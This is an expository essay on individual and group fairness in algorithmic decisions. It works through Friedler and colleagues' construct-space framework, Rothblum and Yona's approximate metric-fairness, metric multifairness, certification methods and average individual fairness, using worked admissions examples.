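Ben's low score may be bad luck, and statisticians have standard methods for handling random noise. The framework mainly addresses structural bias, meaning errors that affect some groups more than others. Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that the SAT's verbal questions function differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability.

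To put a number on structural bias, they divide the change in distances between groups by the average change in distances within groups. They call the ratio group skew:

$$\sigma=\frac{\rho_b}{\rho_w}$$

The distance between two groups is the earthmover distance from the previous section. Both ρ<sub>b</sub> and ρ<sub>w</sub> use the related Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets by the distances among their own members, so it works even when the sets lie in different spaces. For North and South, with two applicants each, the formula reduces to simple arithmetic. The table compares the real test, which took 0.18 only from Ben, with a test that takes 0.18 from everyone at South.

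| Distance | True preparedness | Only Ben loses 0.18 | All of South loses 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the schools | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Within North (Ana and Cleo) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Within South (Ben and Dev) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| **Group skew** | | **1** | **no finite value** |

When only Ben loses points, the distance between the schools changes by 0.09. The distances within them change by 0 and 0.18, an average of 0.09. The skew is therefore 1, meaning the test distorts the comparison between schools no more than the comparisons within them. When all of South loses points, the distance between the schools changes by 0.18 but the distances within them don't change, so the formula for skew divides by zero.

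Friedler and colleagues call this case unlikely and handle it by shifting every point by a small random amount, which makes the ratio finite. Yet an equal penalty for every member of a group is the simplest form that structural bias could take. The measured skew in this clearest case therefore depends on how much noise the analyst chose to add.

They apply the same ratio to the other steps. They call skew between records and decisions direct discrimination, and they call a process non-discriminatory if the skew between construct space and decision space stays below a chosen threshold. Nobody can compute this second skew without knowing where people are in construct space.

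### Assuming that groups are equal

The we're-all-equal assumption fills the gap by holding that the earthmover distance between any two groups in construct space is smaller than some small ε. Individuals may still differ by any amount, as long as each group has about the same mix of them. Friedler and colleagues allow two readings of the assumption, and the mathematics is the same for both. The groups may really be alike, or the college may decide to treat them as alike because it attributes any difference to things outside people's control, such as the local school.

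A group fairness mechanism is a rule that gives all groups nearly the same distribution of decisions, so that any two groups are at most ε′ apart in decision space. For yes/no decisions, this is approximate statistical parity. According to Theorem 4.3, such a rule is non-discriminatory if the groups are equal to begin with. The groups start at most ε apart and end at most ε′ apart, so no distance between them can change by more than the larger of the two numbers. This caps the top of the ratio. The random shifts keep the bottom above some η, and therefore

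$$\sigma\le\frac{\max(\varepsilon,\varepsilon')}{\eta}$$

The proof does not use observed space, so the guarantee holds however biased the records are. The strength of the guarantee depends on η, the amount of added noise. With ε and ε′ both at 0.01, the skew is at most 1 if η is 0.01, but the bound rises to 10 if η is 0.001.

The theorem also ignores which members of a group receive the good decisions. In the self-fulfilling prophecy, the two groups are exactly equal in construct space and have equal hiring rates, so the firm counts as non-discriminatory even though it hired only the unqualified half of the minority. Friedler and colleagues discuss a milder version, in which the firm invites unqualified minority candidates to interview and then hires none of them. Their framework detects the discrimination in that version because it counts only final hires, but it would not detect it if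 the firm hired those candidates.

### Does a belief about the data dictate the kind of rule?

Each worldview has its own kind of rule, and Friedler and colleagues argue that no rule works under both. Their argument uses two groups that really differ, with records that exaggerate the difference. Suppose again that the test lowers every South applicant's score by 0.18, and that the schools' average preparedness differs by 0.11. An individual fairness mechanism that sets chances equal to scores gives North an average chance of 0.65 and South 0.36, a gap of 0.29 that includes the test's bias. But if the records are accurate and the schools do differ, a rule that equalizes their average chances must give some equally prepared applicants different chances.

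They allow one exception. If the groups are equal and the records are accurate, both assumptions hold, and the earthmover theorem of Dwork and colleagues ensures that individually fair rules also come close to parity. Outside that case, the claim rests on examples like the one above, which don't apply to a different kind of individual rule. If the college knows that the test lowered the score of everyone at South by 0.18, it can add 0.18 back before comparing applicants. All distances are then correct, and no group rule is necessary.

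Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, builds a general reply on this possibility. If a college concludes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from group A by an average of 100 points, it can require statistical parity, or it can treat an applicant from group A with 1500 points as similar to one from group B with 1600. If it instead believes that the gap comes from personal choices, it can compare raw scores, or it can use equal calibration, a group measure that requires a given predicted chance of success to be equally accurate for both groups.

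| Belief about the gap between groups | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from unjust structures | Metric with adjusted scores | Statistical parity |
| It comes from personal choices | Metric with raw scores | Equal calibration |

On this view, the real conflict is between the rows. A bank faces the same choice when its records show more late repayments by women. If clerks gave men more time to pay, the bank can correct the women's records or require parity in lending. Both remedies follow from the belief that the records misrepresent women. A man who loses a loan to a woman with a worse raw record may object to either remedy.

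Binns is right that an individual measure can express a belief in structural bias. But a group correction is only as accurate as the group's average is for each member. The real test lowered Ben's score by 0.18 and did not change Dev's, an average reduction of 0.09 for South. If the college adds 0.09 to both scores, Ben's will be 0.09 too low and Dev's 0.09 too high. The gap between their scores will still be 0.30 instead of 0.48, so the distortion remains 0.18.

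This also weakens Binns's claim that applicants with better raw scores cannot complain about the correction unless they reject the assumption that the groups are equal. Cleo is 0.20 better prepared than Dev but only 0.11 ahead after the correction. Cleo can object to that and still accept that South's applicants have a harder time on average.

No metric can capture everything applicants want from fairness. In legal philosophy, individual justice is the idea that a judge should consider each case on its own facts, including facts that no form records. Binns points out that individual fairness does not provide this. A program must treat two people with the same record alike, even if their circumstances are very different, and in that sense it still treats them as members of a group.

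### How far this departs from fairness through awareness

Friedler and colleagues classify *Fairness Through Awareness* as taking the WYSIWYG ("what you see is what you get") view. They take its metric to be the distance in construct space, and argue that nobody can know that distance without assuming the records are accurate.

Dwork and colleagues had anticipated much of this, since their ideal metric expresses the truth about who is similar to whom. It measures distances between real individuals rather than between the possible ways of encoding them as data. With such a metric, their condition already compares people in construct space. They also accept that a college may want to "adjust" a metric, and mention adding points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students. A college that does this rejects the assumption that what it sees is what it gets.

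The two papers therefore share an ideal but differ in how they treat departures from it. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, the guarantee is relative to the metric the regulator supplies, and the method works the same way whether that metric is right or wrong. A rule can satisfy the condition exactly and still treat Ana and Ben very differently. Theorem 4.1 shows how large the difference can get. This helps a regulator who has to approve a metric, because it turns a vague worry that the metric may be wrong into a question about the size of δ. Answering it still requires some independent evidence about construct space.

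### Outcomes can be mismeasured too

The original framework distinguishes true attributes from recorded ones only for the inputs to a decision, but the same gap exists for outcomes. Colleges may want students who will do well, but they can later check only a grade average.

A revision of the framework from 2021 therefore has four spaces. It splits the features of a person into a construct and an observed version, such as grit and the survey score, and does the same for decisions. How well a student will do in college belongs to construct decision space, and the student's grade average after the first year belongs to observed decision space. Individual fairness now requires that people with similar construct features receive similar construct decisions. A real program only connects records to records, so its designer has to make the WYSIWYG assumption twice, once for features and once for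 decisions. By the same reasoning as in Theorem 4.1, the errors add up:

$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon+\delta_{\text{features}}+\delta'+\delta_{\text{decisions}}$$

If the distance between two students' grade averages can differ from the distance between their success by up to 0.05, the bound for Ana and Ben rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

The four-space version suits predictions better than decisions in the ordinary sense. A predicted grade can be a poor measure of success, but the rejection letter, which is what affects Ben, doesn't measure anything. Because the revision defines fairness in terms of an idealised process, it makes it harder to say whether the college has treated Ben fairly.

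Defining similarity in construct space clarifies what error rates assume. ProPublica's comparison of false positives in Florida counted people as reoffenders if the police arrested them again. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, some of the recorded outcomes are wrong, and so are the error rates. Equality of false positive rates is a group measure, but it still relies on the WYSIWYG assumption that recorded outcomes match actual ones.

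Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, had already worked out this connection for groups. They write *Y′* for the true outcome, such as whether a person reoffends, *Y* for the recorded outcome, such as an arrest, and *Ŷ* for the prediction. *Z* is the person's group. Their versions of the worldviews are exact: "we're all equal" means that *Y′* is independent of *Z*, and WYSIWYG means that *Y′* = *Y*. They then say that a model amplifies disparity if its predictions differ between the groups by more than the true outcomes do. For yes/no outcomes, this means

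$$\big|\Pr[\hat Y{=}1\mid Z{=}0]-\Pr[\hat Y{=}1\mid Z{=}1]\big|>\big|\Pr[Y'{=}1\mid Z{=}0]-\Pr[Y'{=}1\mid Z{=}1]\big|$$

A test for discrimination should catch every model that amplifies disparity and pass any model that predicts the truth perfectly. Yeom and Tschantz prove that statistical parity meets both requirements if the groups are equal. Equal false positive and false negative rates meet both if the records are accurate. Each worldview leads to a group test, which supports the view that a belief about the data does not settle the choice between group and individual measures.

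They also doubt that either worldview is ever entirely true, and propose a scale between them. Let α be the share of the recorded gap between groups that is real, so that α = 0 when the groups are equal and α = 1 when the recorded gap is accurate. The corresponding test allows the gap in predictions to be at most α times the recorded gap. Suppose the police rearrest 50% of one group and 30% of another, and half of the gap is real. The model may then flag the groups at rates that differ by up to 10 percentage points. An analyst who assumes α = 1 would allow a difference of 20 points, twice the real gap. One who assumes α = 0 would require equal rates, which would limit the model's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, to at most 95%.

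With this scale, an institution may not have to choose one worldview and reject the other. In their survey *Fairness in Ranking*, Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) find that many methods for ranking people fall between the two, and that some have a setting for moving from one to the other. But no data set contains α, and Yeom and Tschantz leave its value to social research and public debate.

They acknowledge that their criterion has the same limitation as Theorem 4.3. In one of their examples, as in the malicious firm case, both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate even though the model judges everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other incorrectly.

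### Is the construct ability or potential?

So far, Ben's preparedness has been a fixed number that the test measured incorrectly. Suppose instead that the test was accurate and South taught Ben badly. His preparedness is now 0.60, but it could have reached 0.78 at a better school. Whether the college should correct for this depends on what it wants to know about Ben.

Friedler and colleagues let the college decide whether construct space represents applicants' achievement at the time of admission, their potential at birth, or what they would be like if their class backgrounds had been equal. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that this merges what people are born with and the abilities they actually develop. They add a potential space for the first and reserve construct space for the second. "Life's bias" covers the influences, such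 as schools and parents' income, that turn equal potential into unequal ability, while measurement bias arises between ability and test score.

The we're-all-equal assumption then splits into two, because groups may have equal potential without having equal present ability. For example, Zehlike and colleagues report that the average SAT mathematics score in the United States in 2015 was 428 for black students, 457 for Latino students, 534 for white students and 598 for Asian students, and that people often attribute the gaps to inequalities early in life. If so, the scores may fairly measure what the students can do now. Someone who believes in equal potential will still see the gaps as the product of bias, but someone who wants to know which students can follow a calculus course next autumn may not want to correct the scores.

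Hertweck and colleagues conclude that whether people were treated justly before a decision cannot by itself determine whether the decision should satisfy statistical parity. They construct two counterexamples to the rule that parity should be required exactly when a gap between groups comes from injustice or mismeasurement.

Recent work has adopted the spaces and worldviews but mostly dropped the distances. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, try to compute something like construct space. They imagine a world in which a protected attribute, such as sex or race, has no effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. For a loan, they estimate what each applicant's debts and credit amount would have been in that world, then train the model on the adjusted data. In simulations and on American mortgage records, models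 trained this way satisfied several group fairness measures at once without losing accuracy.

They argue that individual and group fairness no longer conflict in such a world, because people who are equal there are treated equally and the groups repay at the same rate. This agreement is built into the definition of the imagined world, so it cannot show that the definition is right. They say equalising the groups makes sense if past discrimination and biased data explain the entire difference between them. In the simulations, they could compare their adjusted data with the fair world they had programmed, but there is no such world to compare with data on real mortgage applicants.

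Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*, start from aptitude, a quality that matters for the task and doesn't depend on group membership. The same aptitude may correspond to different recorded facts for men and women. Their method translates between these records, so an auditor can find the female counterpart of a male applicant's record and check whether the program treats the two equivalently. They illustrate it with German credit data. The translation assumes that each aptitude corresponds to exactly one profile in each group. It can therefore capture a bias against all of South, but it can't account for Ben, whose record differs from those of equally able people in the same group.

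The framework has also been applied where nobody decides about a real person. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to invent an American chief executive, 30 times each. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, whereas women make up 33.0% of actual American chief executives and 49.8% of residents. Using a version of Hertweck and colleagues' diagram, they argue that the 33.0% results from schooling, screening and hiring, and doesn't show which of these influences a model should reproduce. They use the resident population as the standard, unless the purpose is to simulate a real workforce. In a larger test, they measured the same 51,840 invented characters against this standard and against equal shares for every category. For a given country and role, the measured deviation differed by 0.279 to 0.355 on average,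 on a scale from 0 to 1.

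## What if the rule may fail for a few pairs of people?

Fairness through awareness and (ε, ε′)-fairness both make a promise about every pair of people. A college with a fixed list of applicants can keep such a promise, because it can check all the pairs and change the chances that break the Lipschitz condition. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, gives a formula for the smallest change that will do. If *h*(*u*) is the chance that the college first gave applicant *u*, someone's chance must move by at least

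$$r=\frac{1}{2}\max_{u,v}\,\max\{0,\ |h(u)-h(v)|-d(u,v)\}$$

and nobody's has to move further. For the cut-off at 0.55, the worst pair is Ben and Cleo, so *r* is (1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45. Shah's method repairs the rule by giving Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev chances of 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35.

Most institutions, though, learn a rule from past cases and then apply it to new people. In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona (2018) study the Lipschitz condition, which they call metric-fairness, in this setting.

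### Why checking a sample is not enough

Suppose one applicant in 1,000 went to a certain small school, and the learned rule rejects all of that school's applicants whatever their scores. A random sample of 500 past applicants has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The rule can then satisfy the condition for every pair in the sample and still break it when the first applicant from the school arrives. A larger sample would probably expose this rule, but not a rule that mistreats an even smaller group.

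If the rule fails for even one pair of people, it violates the exact fairness condition. A few errors hardly affect accuracy, by contrast, since a rule that is wrong about one person in 1,000 is still 99.9% accurate. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* notes a related problem in experiments, where the Lipschitz parameter can vary a lot because it is a maximum over all pairs.

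Some rules need no sample because they satisfy the condition for every possible applicant. One such rule sets each applicant's chance equal to their test score. It is harder to determine whether a computer can find an accurate rule of this kind for any metric that a regulator might impose.

### A task that exact fairness makes intractable

Rothblum and Yona answer no, using a task that would be trivial without the fairness condition. In the simplified version, each person is represented by a list of *n* yes-or-no facts, all lists are equally common, and the first fact alone determines who is qualified. A rule based on that fact is linear and never wrong. The only difficulty is the metric, which may be harmless or may only appear to be.

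Under a harmless metric, any two people are at distance 1, so every rule satisfies the fairness condition. Under a trap metric, each qualified person has a "hidden counterpart", an unqualified person at distance 0, and all other pairs are at distance 1. A perfectly fair rule must give both people in such a pair the same chance *p* of being labeled "qualified". Its error is 1 − *p* for the qualified person and *p* for the unqualified one, which averages one half for any *p*, so no perfectly fair rule is more accurate than a coin flip.

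The learner receives a full description of the metric but can't tell which kind of metric it is. The description contains a string of 2*n* bits and a recipe for computing distances. For two people who differ on the first fact, the pattern of which other *n* − 1 facts they differ on is the input to a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. If the output equals the string in the description, the distance is 0.

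For a trap metric, the string came from the generator, so some pattern matches it, and a person's counterpart is whoever differs from them in that pattern. For a harmless metric, the string is truly random. The generator can produce at most one in 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> of the possible strings, so almost certainly no pattern matches it.

Telling the two kinds of metric apart would mean breaking the generator, which no efficient algorithm can do if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and their existence is a minimal assumption in cryptography. An efficient learner must therefore behave almost identically under both kinds. If it never violates the condition under a trap metric, its error there is one half, so its error is also close to one half under a harmless metric, even though a perfectly fair and perfectly accurate rule exists in that case.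 If it sometimes outputs the accurate rule, it will violate the condition about as often when the metric is a trap.

The result rules out only an efficient learner that works for every metric, and Rothblum and Yona call their metrics "arguably contrived". Exact fairness may still be tractable for credit scores or school grades. A learner with unlimited time could try all the rules and check all the pairs.

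### Allowing a small share of failures

Learning theory usually asks for a rule that is probably approximately correct: with high probability over the choice of sample, it makes few errors in the population. Rothblum and Yona ask for fairness in the same sense. A rule *h* is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if

$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim\mathcal D}\big[\,|h(x)-h(x')|>d(x,x')+\gamma\,\big]\le\alpha$$

Here *x* and *x*′ are two people drawn independently from the population 𝒟. A pair fails if the difference in their chances exceeds their distance by more than the slack γ, and α is the largest share of pairs that may fail. The learner may also miss this target with a small probability δ, because the sample may be unrepresentative.

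If we measure distance by true preparedness, the college that sets chances equal to test scores breaks the rule for only one of the six pairs of applicants, Ana and Ben. Their chances differ by 0.20 and the distance between them is 0.02, so they exceed the limit by 0.18. If we count each pair once, the college meets the definition with α = 1/6 and no slack (γ = 0), or with α = 0 and γ = 0.18.

### From the sample to the population

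The relaxed condition carries over from a sample to the population, but the proof depends on how one counts failures. A sample of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, and each person appears in 99 of them. One unusual applicant like Ben can therefore account for 99 failures, so the pairs are not independent. Rothblum and Yona count failures on a matching, which pairs people off so that nobody appears twice. This leaves only 50 pairs, but they are independent, so standard statistical theorems apply. Using all the pairs would also work but would not give faster convergence.

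The theorem covers every rule in a class at once, because the learner picks its rule after seeing the data. The richer the class, the more easily some rule in it will look fair by luck. Rademacher complexity measures this richness by how well the rules can fit random noise. If it is *r*/√*m* for a sample of *m* people, then a sample of size

$$m=O\!\left(\frac{r^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon_\alpha^2\,\epsilon_\gamma^2}\right)$$

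is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that is (α, γ)-fair on the sample is then (α + ε<sub>α</sub>, γ + ε<sub>γ</sub>)-fair in the population. The loss in γ arises because a pair switches abruptly from success to failure at the threshold. The proof replaces this jump with a steep ramp, and the width of the ramp becomes extra slack.

Halving both error terms multiplies the required sample by 16. The constants are also large, so for linear rules, with ε<sub>α</sub>, ε<sub>γ</sub> and δ all at 0.05, the explicit bound requires about 1.3 billion people. The theorem shows that fairness generalizes in principle, but it doesn't help a college estimate how much data it needs. Auditing one finished rule takes far less data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 600 independent pairs of new people give 95% confidence that the true failure rate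 is less than 5 percentage points above the measured one.

Recent work on generalization has mostly turned to group measures. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) studies the gap between fairness in training data and in the population, using statistical parity as an example. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) proves bounds for several group measures. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) finds that parity carries over to the population if the learned rule does not depend too closely on the sample and neither group is too small. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) keeps the metric but applies it to language models, treating each pair of a question and a possible answer as an individual.

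### Finding an accurate rule efficiently

The learner still has to find the most accurate rule among those that are fair on the sample. This is hard when fairness depends on counting the pairs for which a rule fails. Two rules may each fail for a different 1% of pairs, and a blend of the two may fail for all of those pairs. The acceptable rules therefore do not form a convex set, which fast optimization methods require.

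Rothblum and Yona get around this by limiting the average size of the failures instead of their number. For a matching *M*, they require

$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,x')\in M}\max\{0,\ |h(x)-h(x')|-d(x,x')\}\le\alpha\gamma$$

If more than a fraction α of the pairs exceeded their distance by more than γ, this average would be above αγ, so the new condition implies the old one on the sample. The new condition is also convex for linear rules.

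This can reduce accuracy. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the average excess may be only 0.0005. The learner's rule will then be about as accurate as the best rule that fails for, say, 0.04% of pairs with a slack of 0.0001, but perhaps less accurate than the best rule that fails for 1% with a slack of 0.05. It will still be nearly as accurate as the best perfectly fair rule in the class.

This gives an efficient algorithm for linear predictors, which give a person with features *x* a chance of (1 + ⟨*w*, *x*⟩)/2, where ⟨*w*, *x*⟩ is a weighted sum of the features between −1 and 1. Such a chance can rise only gradually. An employer who wants candidates above a certain quality needs something closer to a cut-off, such as the logistic predictor

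$$h(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4\ell\langle w,x\rangle}}$$

where a larger ℓ makes the transition steeper. The fairness constraints are no longer convex in *w*. Rothblum and Yona's algorithm therefore moves the data into a much larger space, where linear rules can imitate logistic ones, and learns a linear rule there. It is efficient for any fixed limit on ℓ, but its running time grows exponentially with that limit.

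### Who can fall through

Among 1,000 people there are 499,500 pairs, so α = 0.01 allows 4,995 of them to fail. If all 1,000 people are similar, a rule can treat five of them differently from everyone else, including each other, which makes 4,985 pairs fail. Treating a sixth person this way would exceed the limit. A decision-maker may choose the five deliberately, and none of them can prove a breach by pointing to a similar person who fared better.

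Five is the figure when everyone is similar to everyone. Suppose instead that the population falls into separate groups, with distance 0 inside a group and distance 1 between groups:

| Groups of similar people | Similar pairs | People a rule can treat unlike everyone similar to them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 group of 1,000 | 499,500 | 5 |
| 10 groups of 100 | 49,500 | 50 (five in each group) |
| 100 groups of 10 | 4,500 | all 1,000 |

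In the last row, similar pairs make up less than 1% of all pairs, so a rule can fail for every one of them and still pass. (Everyone in a group of ten can get a noticeably different chance only if γ is below about 0.11.) The hidden counterparts are an extreme case. With 20 facts per person, the chance that two random people are counterparts is less than one in a million. The rule based on the first fact therefore passes with a tiny α, even though it treats each person the opposite way from the one person who is identical to them under the metric.

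Rothblum and Yona use α to limit how many people can experience many failures of the rule. If α₁ × α₂ is at least α, then at most a share α₁ of people can each experience failures in comparisons with more than a share α₂ of the population. With α = 0.01 and α₁ = α₂ = 0.1, at most 100 of the 1,000 people can each experience failures with more than 100 others. This gives some protection to people with many peers, but for someone with only nine similar people, the rule could fail in all nine comparisons without reaching that limit.

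They also argue that the definition protects every group much larger than α, including groups that nobody named in advance. The subgroup method of Kearns, Neel and colleagues protects only groups fixed beforehand. But the argument holds only if similar pairs are common. Suppose each of the 100 groups of ten contains five men and five women, and a rule admits all the men and no women. Only 2,500 pairs fail, about 0.5% of the total, so the rule passes with α = 0.01 even though it discriminates against half the population.

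The danger is small when the metric is a single test score, because most people then have many close peers. It grows when the metric takes many qualities into account. A regulator should therefore compare α with the share of pairs that are similar, which depends on how close two people must be to count as similar. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) finds that most research on Lipschitz-style audits tries to improve the distance metric and leaves this tolerance unspecified or dependent on the method.

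### Similar treatment on average over sets of pairs

Approximate metric-fairness still assumes that the learner knows the distance between any two people. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, assume only that it can obtain noisy distances for a limited number of random pairs, for example from a panel of experts. Their definition, metric multifairness, starts from a collection 𝒞 of "comparisons", each of which is a set *S* of pairs of people. A rule *f* must satisfy, for every *S* in the collection,

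$$\mathop{\mathbb E}_{(x,x')\sim S}\big[|f(x)-f(x')|\big]\le\mathop{\mathbb E}_{(x,x')\sim S}\big[d(x,x')\big]+\tau$$

Both averages cover the pairs in *S*, weighted by how often the experts' sample would include them, for one decision task. Average individual fairness averages over tasks instead. The left side is the average gap in treatment within a pair, and the right side is the average distance plus a small slack τ. Because the gaps are absolute values, a pair in which the first person does better can't offset one in which the second does better. But a pair that is treated more alike than it needs to be can offset one that is treated too differently.

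For example, suppose *S* contains two pairs, Ana with Ben and Ben with Cleo, and the college again sets chances equal to scores. The gaps in chances are 0.20 and 0.10, which average 0.15. The distances in preparedness are 0.02 and 0.28, which also average 0.15. The rule just passes, even though the gap in chances between Ana and Ben is much larger than their distance in preparedness. If the collection also included the set containing only Ana and Ben, the rule would fail.

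The protection this definition gives thus depends on the collection of sets. If every pair is its own set, the definition becomes the Lipschitz condition with slack τ. If the sets only compare whole races or sexes, the protection is weak. Suppose one race has better credit on average, so that the average distance between the races is large. A bank could then treat everyone of that race better, and even favour its unqualified members over qualified members of the other race.

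Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a large collection of overlapping sets, such as all those that a short decision tree can pick out. With such a collection, nobody has to know in advance which sets contain similar people. If the average distance between pairs in a set is at most ε, a multifair rule satisfies the condition with slack (ε + τ)/*p* for at least a share 1 − *p* of the set's pairs. With ε = 0.02, τ = 0.03 and *p* = 0.25, the gap exceeds the distance by at most 0.20 for at least three quarters of the pairs.

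If each set makes up at least a share β of the sampled pairs, the number of distances needed is roughly

$$\frac{\log(|\mathcal C|/\delta)}{\beta\,\tau^2}$$

The number of distances needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so protecting a trillion sets takes about twice as many distances as protecting a million. It does not depend on how complicated the metric is. The experts can also choose which pairs to sample, so they can make similar pairs common in the sample even if they are rare in the population.

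The learning algorithm improves the rule in small steps. At each step it looks for a set on which the rule clearly breaks the constraint. If it finds one, it adjusts the rule to shrink the violation. Otherwise it adjusts the rule to reduce the loss. The final rule is the average of the versions for which the algorithm found no clear violation. An institution can also use the algorithm to correct an existing model's predictions for a fixed list of people, but the guarantee then covers only that list.

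Two lower bounds limit any improvement. Kim and colleagues prove that a learner needs a number of distances at least proportional to log |𝒞|, or its predictions will be nearly useless. A small sample therefore cannot support a guarantee for every large set of pairs. The second bound concerns the time needed to find violated sets. The search is fast if an efficient algorithm exists for learning the kind of set in the collection, but if one-way functions exist, no efficient method works for all collections, even under the relaxed condition.

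### Proofs that cover every possible person

A certificate is a mathematical proof about all possible inputs to a rule, so it doesn't depend on a sample. Much of the work on certifying neural networks uses a narrower definition of individual fairness. Two people count as similar only if their records are identical apart from a protected attribute such as sex, and similar people must get the same decision. Even this narrower property is hard to prove. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that an earlier attempt to verify 25 classifiers showed 19 to be unfair, left 6 undecided and proved none fair.

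*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) computes how much of the input space it can prove fair. One example is a small hiring network whose inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, years of experience from 0 to 5, and sex. There are 30 combinations of score and experience, and each can describe a man or a woman. The method first tries to prove fairness for all 30 at once. When that fails, it splits the range of scores and tries each part separately. It certifies the 12 combinations with a score of 4 or 5, and then the 6 with a score of 3, so at least 60% of the combinations are provably fair. But the network accepts a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience and rejects a man with the same record.

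This resembles approximate metric-fairness, except that the 60% is a share of possible records instead of a share of real people. If most applicants score 1 or 2, the 60% is weak evidence of how the network treats them.

Zhang and Sun build the guarantee into training. They start from a network that is provably fair but nearly useless, such as one that gives everybody the same answer. They then train it with updates that provably preserve fairness, using randomised response, which protects sensitive attributes by adding randomness to them. The guarantee covers every input, but the narrow definition of fairness limits its value. A network that never receives a person's race satisfies the definition automatically, even if it rejects everyone from certain postcodes.

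Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, keep a general similarity metric. They note that certifying fairness for every input had worked only for networks with a few dozen hidden neurons. Training a network with 32 hidden neurons to meet that standard, they add, could take 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors. The standard also covers people who will never apply for a small business loan, such as a three-year-old billionaire.

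Their alternative covers populations that resemble the observed one. For each person *x*, let *I*(*x*) be the largest difference between the network's prediction for *x* and its prediction for anyone within a fixed distance of *x*. The certificate guarantees that

$$\sup_{P^*}\ \mathop{\mathbb E}_{x\sim P^*}[I(x)]\le\epsilon$$

where *P*\* ranges over all populations within a chosen earthmover distance of the sample. A college could use this to check that its rule will stay fair if next year's applicants differ somewhat from this year's. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) makes a related connection for the exact condition, proving it equivalent to stability of the predictions when each person's features shift by a small distance.

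This weaker goal let Wicker and colleagues train certifiably fair networks about 100 times larger than before. But the certificate limits an average over people, so an ε of 0.01 still allows one person in 100 to get a completely different prediction than a similar person gets.

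## What does average individual fairness make equal?

Some people face many automated decisions. An advertising system predicts which products will interest each user, and a pupil in a large city may apply to a dozen schools. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi designed average individual fairness (AIF) for such cases. It compares the error rates that different people experience across all these decisions and uses no similarity metric.

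Much of AIF's appeal was that it doesn't need a metric. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2019, wrote that research on individual fairness had stayed purely theoretical because it needed a metric covering everybody. AIF instead needs the correct answer for each person on each task.

### One error rate per person

The definition starts from two distributions. 𝒫 describes the people who might appear, and 𝒬 describes the tasks they might face. A task *f* assigns everyone a correct answer, so *f*(*x*) is 1 if pupil *x* is qualified for a certain school and 0 if not. For each task there is a decision rule *h*<sub>*f*</sub>, which may use chance. A person's individual error rate is the probability that the decision about them is wrong on a randomly drawn task:

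$$e(x)=\mathop{\mathbb E}_{f\sim\mathcal Q}\big[\Pr[h_f(x)\ne f(x)]\big]$$

The rules satisfy (α, β)-AIF if there is some common rate γ for which

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal P}\big[\,|e(x)-\gamma|>\alpha\,\big]\le\beta$$

Here α is the most a person's error rate may differ from γ, and β is the largest share of people whose rates may differ by more. The definition doesn't fix γ, so rules that are wrong about everyone half the time satisfy it with α and β both zero.

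Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each apply to the same ten schools, which have different standards. Ben's test score understates his preparedness, so the schools make more mistakes about him than about the other two.

| Pupil | Schools where qualified | Wrong rejections | Wrong admissions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cleo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

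Suppose these three pupils are the whole population and the ten schools are all the tasks. With α = 0.1 and β = 0, every rate must lie within 0.1 of γ, so no two rates can differ by more than 0.2. Ben's rate differs from the others by 0.3, so the schools fail the requirement. With α = 0.15 they meet it, because all three rates lie within 0.15 of γ = 0.25. They also meet it with α = 0 if one pupil in three may be an exception. Ana and Cleo then match γ = 0.1 exactly, and Ben, the only pupil with reason to complain, is the exception.

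The error rate also ignores the direction of a mistake. Ana and Cleo each got a place they should not have had, while Ben lost four that he should have had. Kearns and colleagues therefore give a second version of the definition, which equalises individual false positive rates:

$$e_{\mathrm{FP}}(x)=\Pr_{f\sim\mathcal Q}\big[h_f(x)=1 \,\big|\, f(x)=0\big]$$

A pupil's false positive rate counts only the schools where the pupil is unqualified. It is 1/2 for Ana, 1/5 for Cleo and 0 for Ben. In admissions the harmful mistake is a wrong rejection, so a regulator who wants to protect Ben would equalise false negative rates, which are 0 for Ana and Cleo and 4/8 for Ben. Both rates use fewer decisions than the overall error rate. Ana's false positive rate comes from two schools, and a pupil who is qualified everywhere has no false positive rate.

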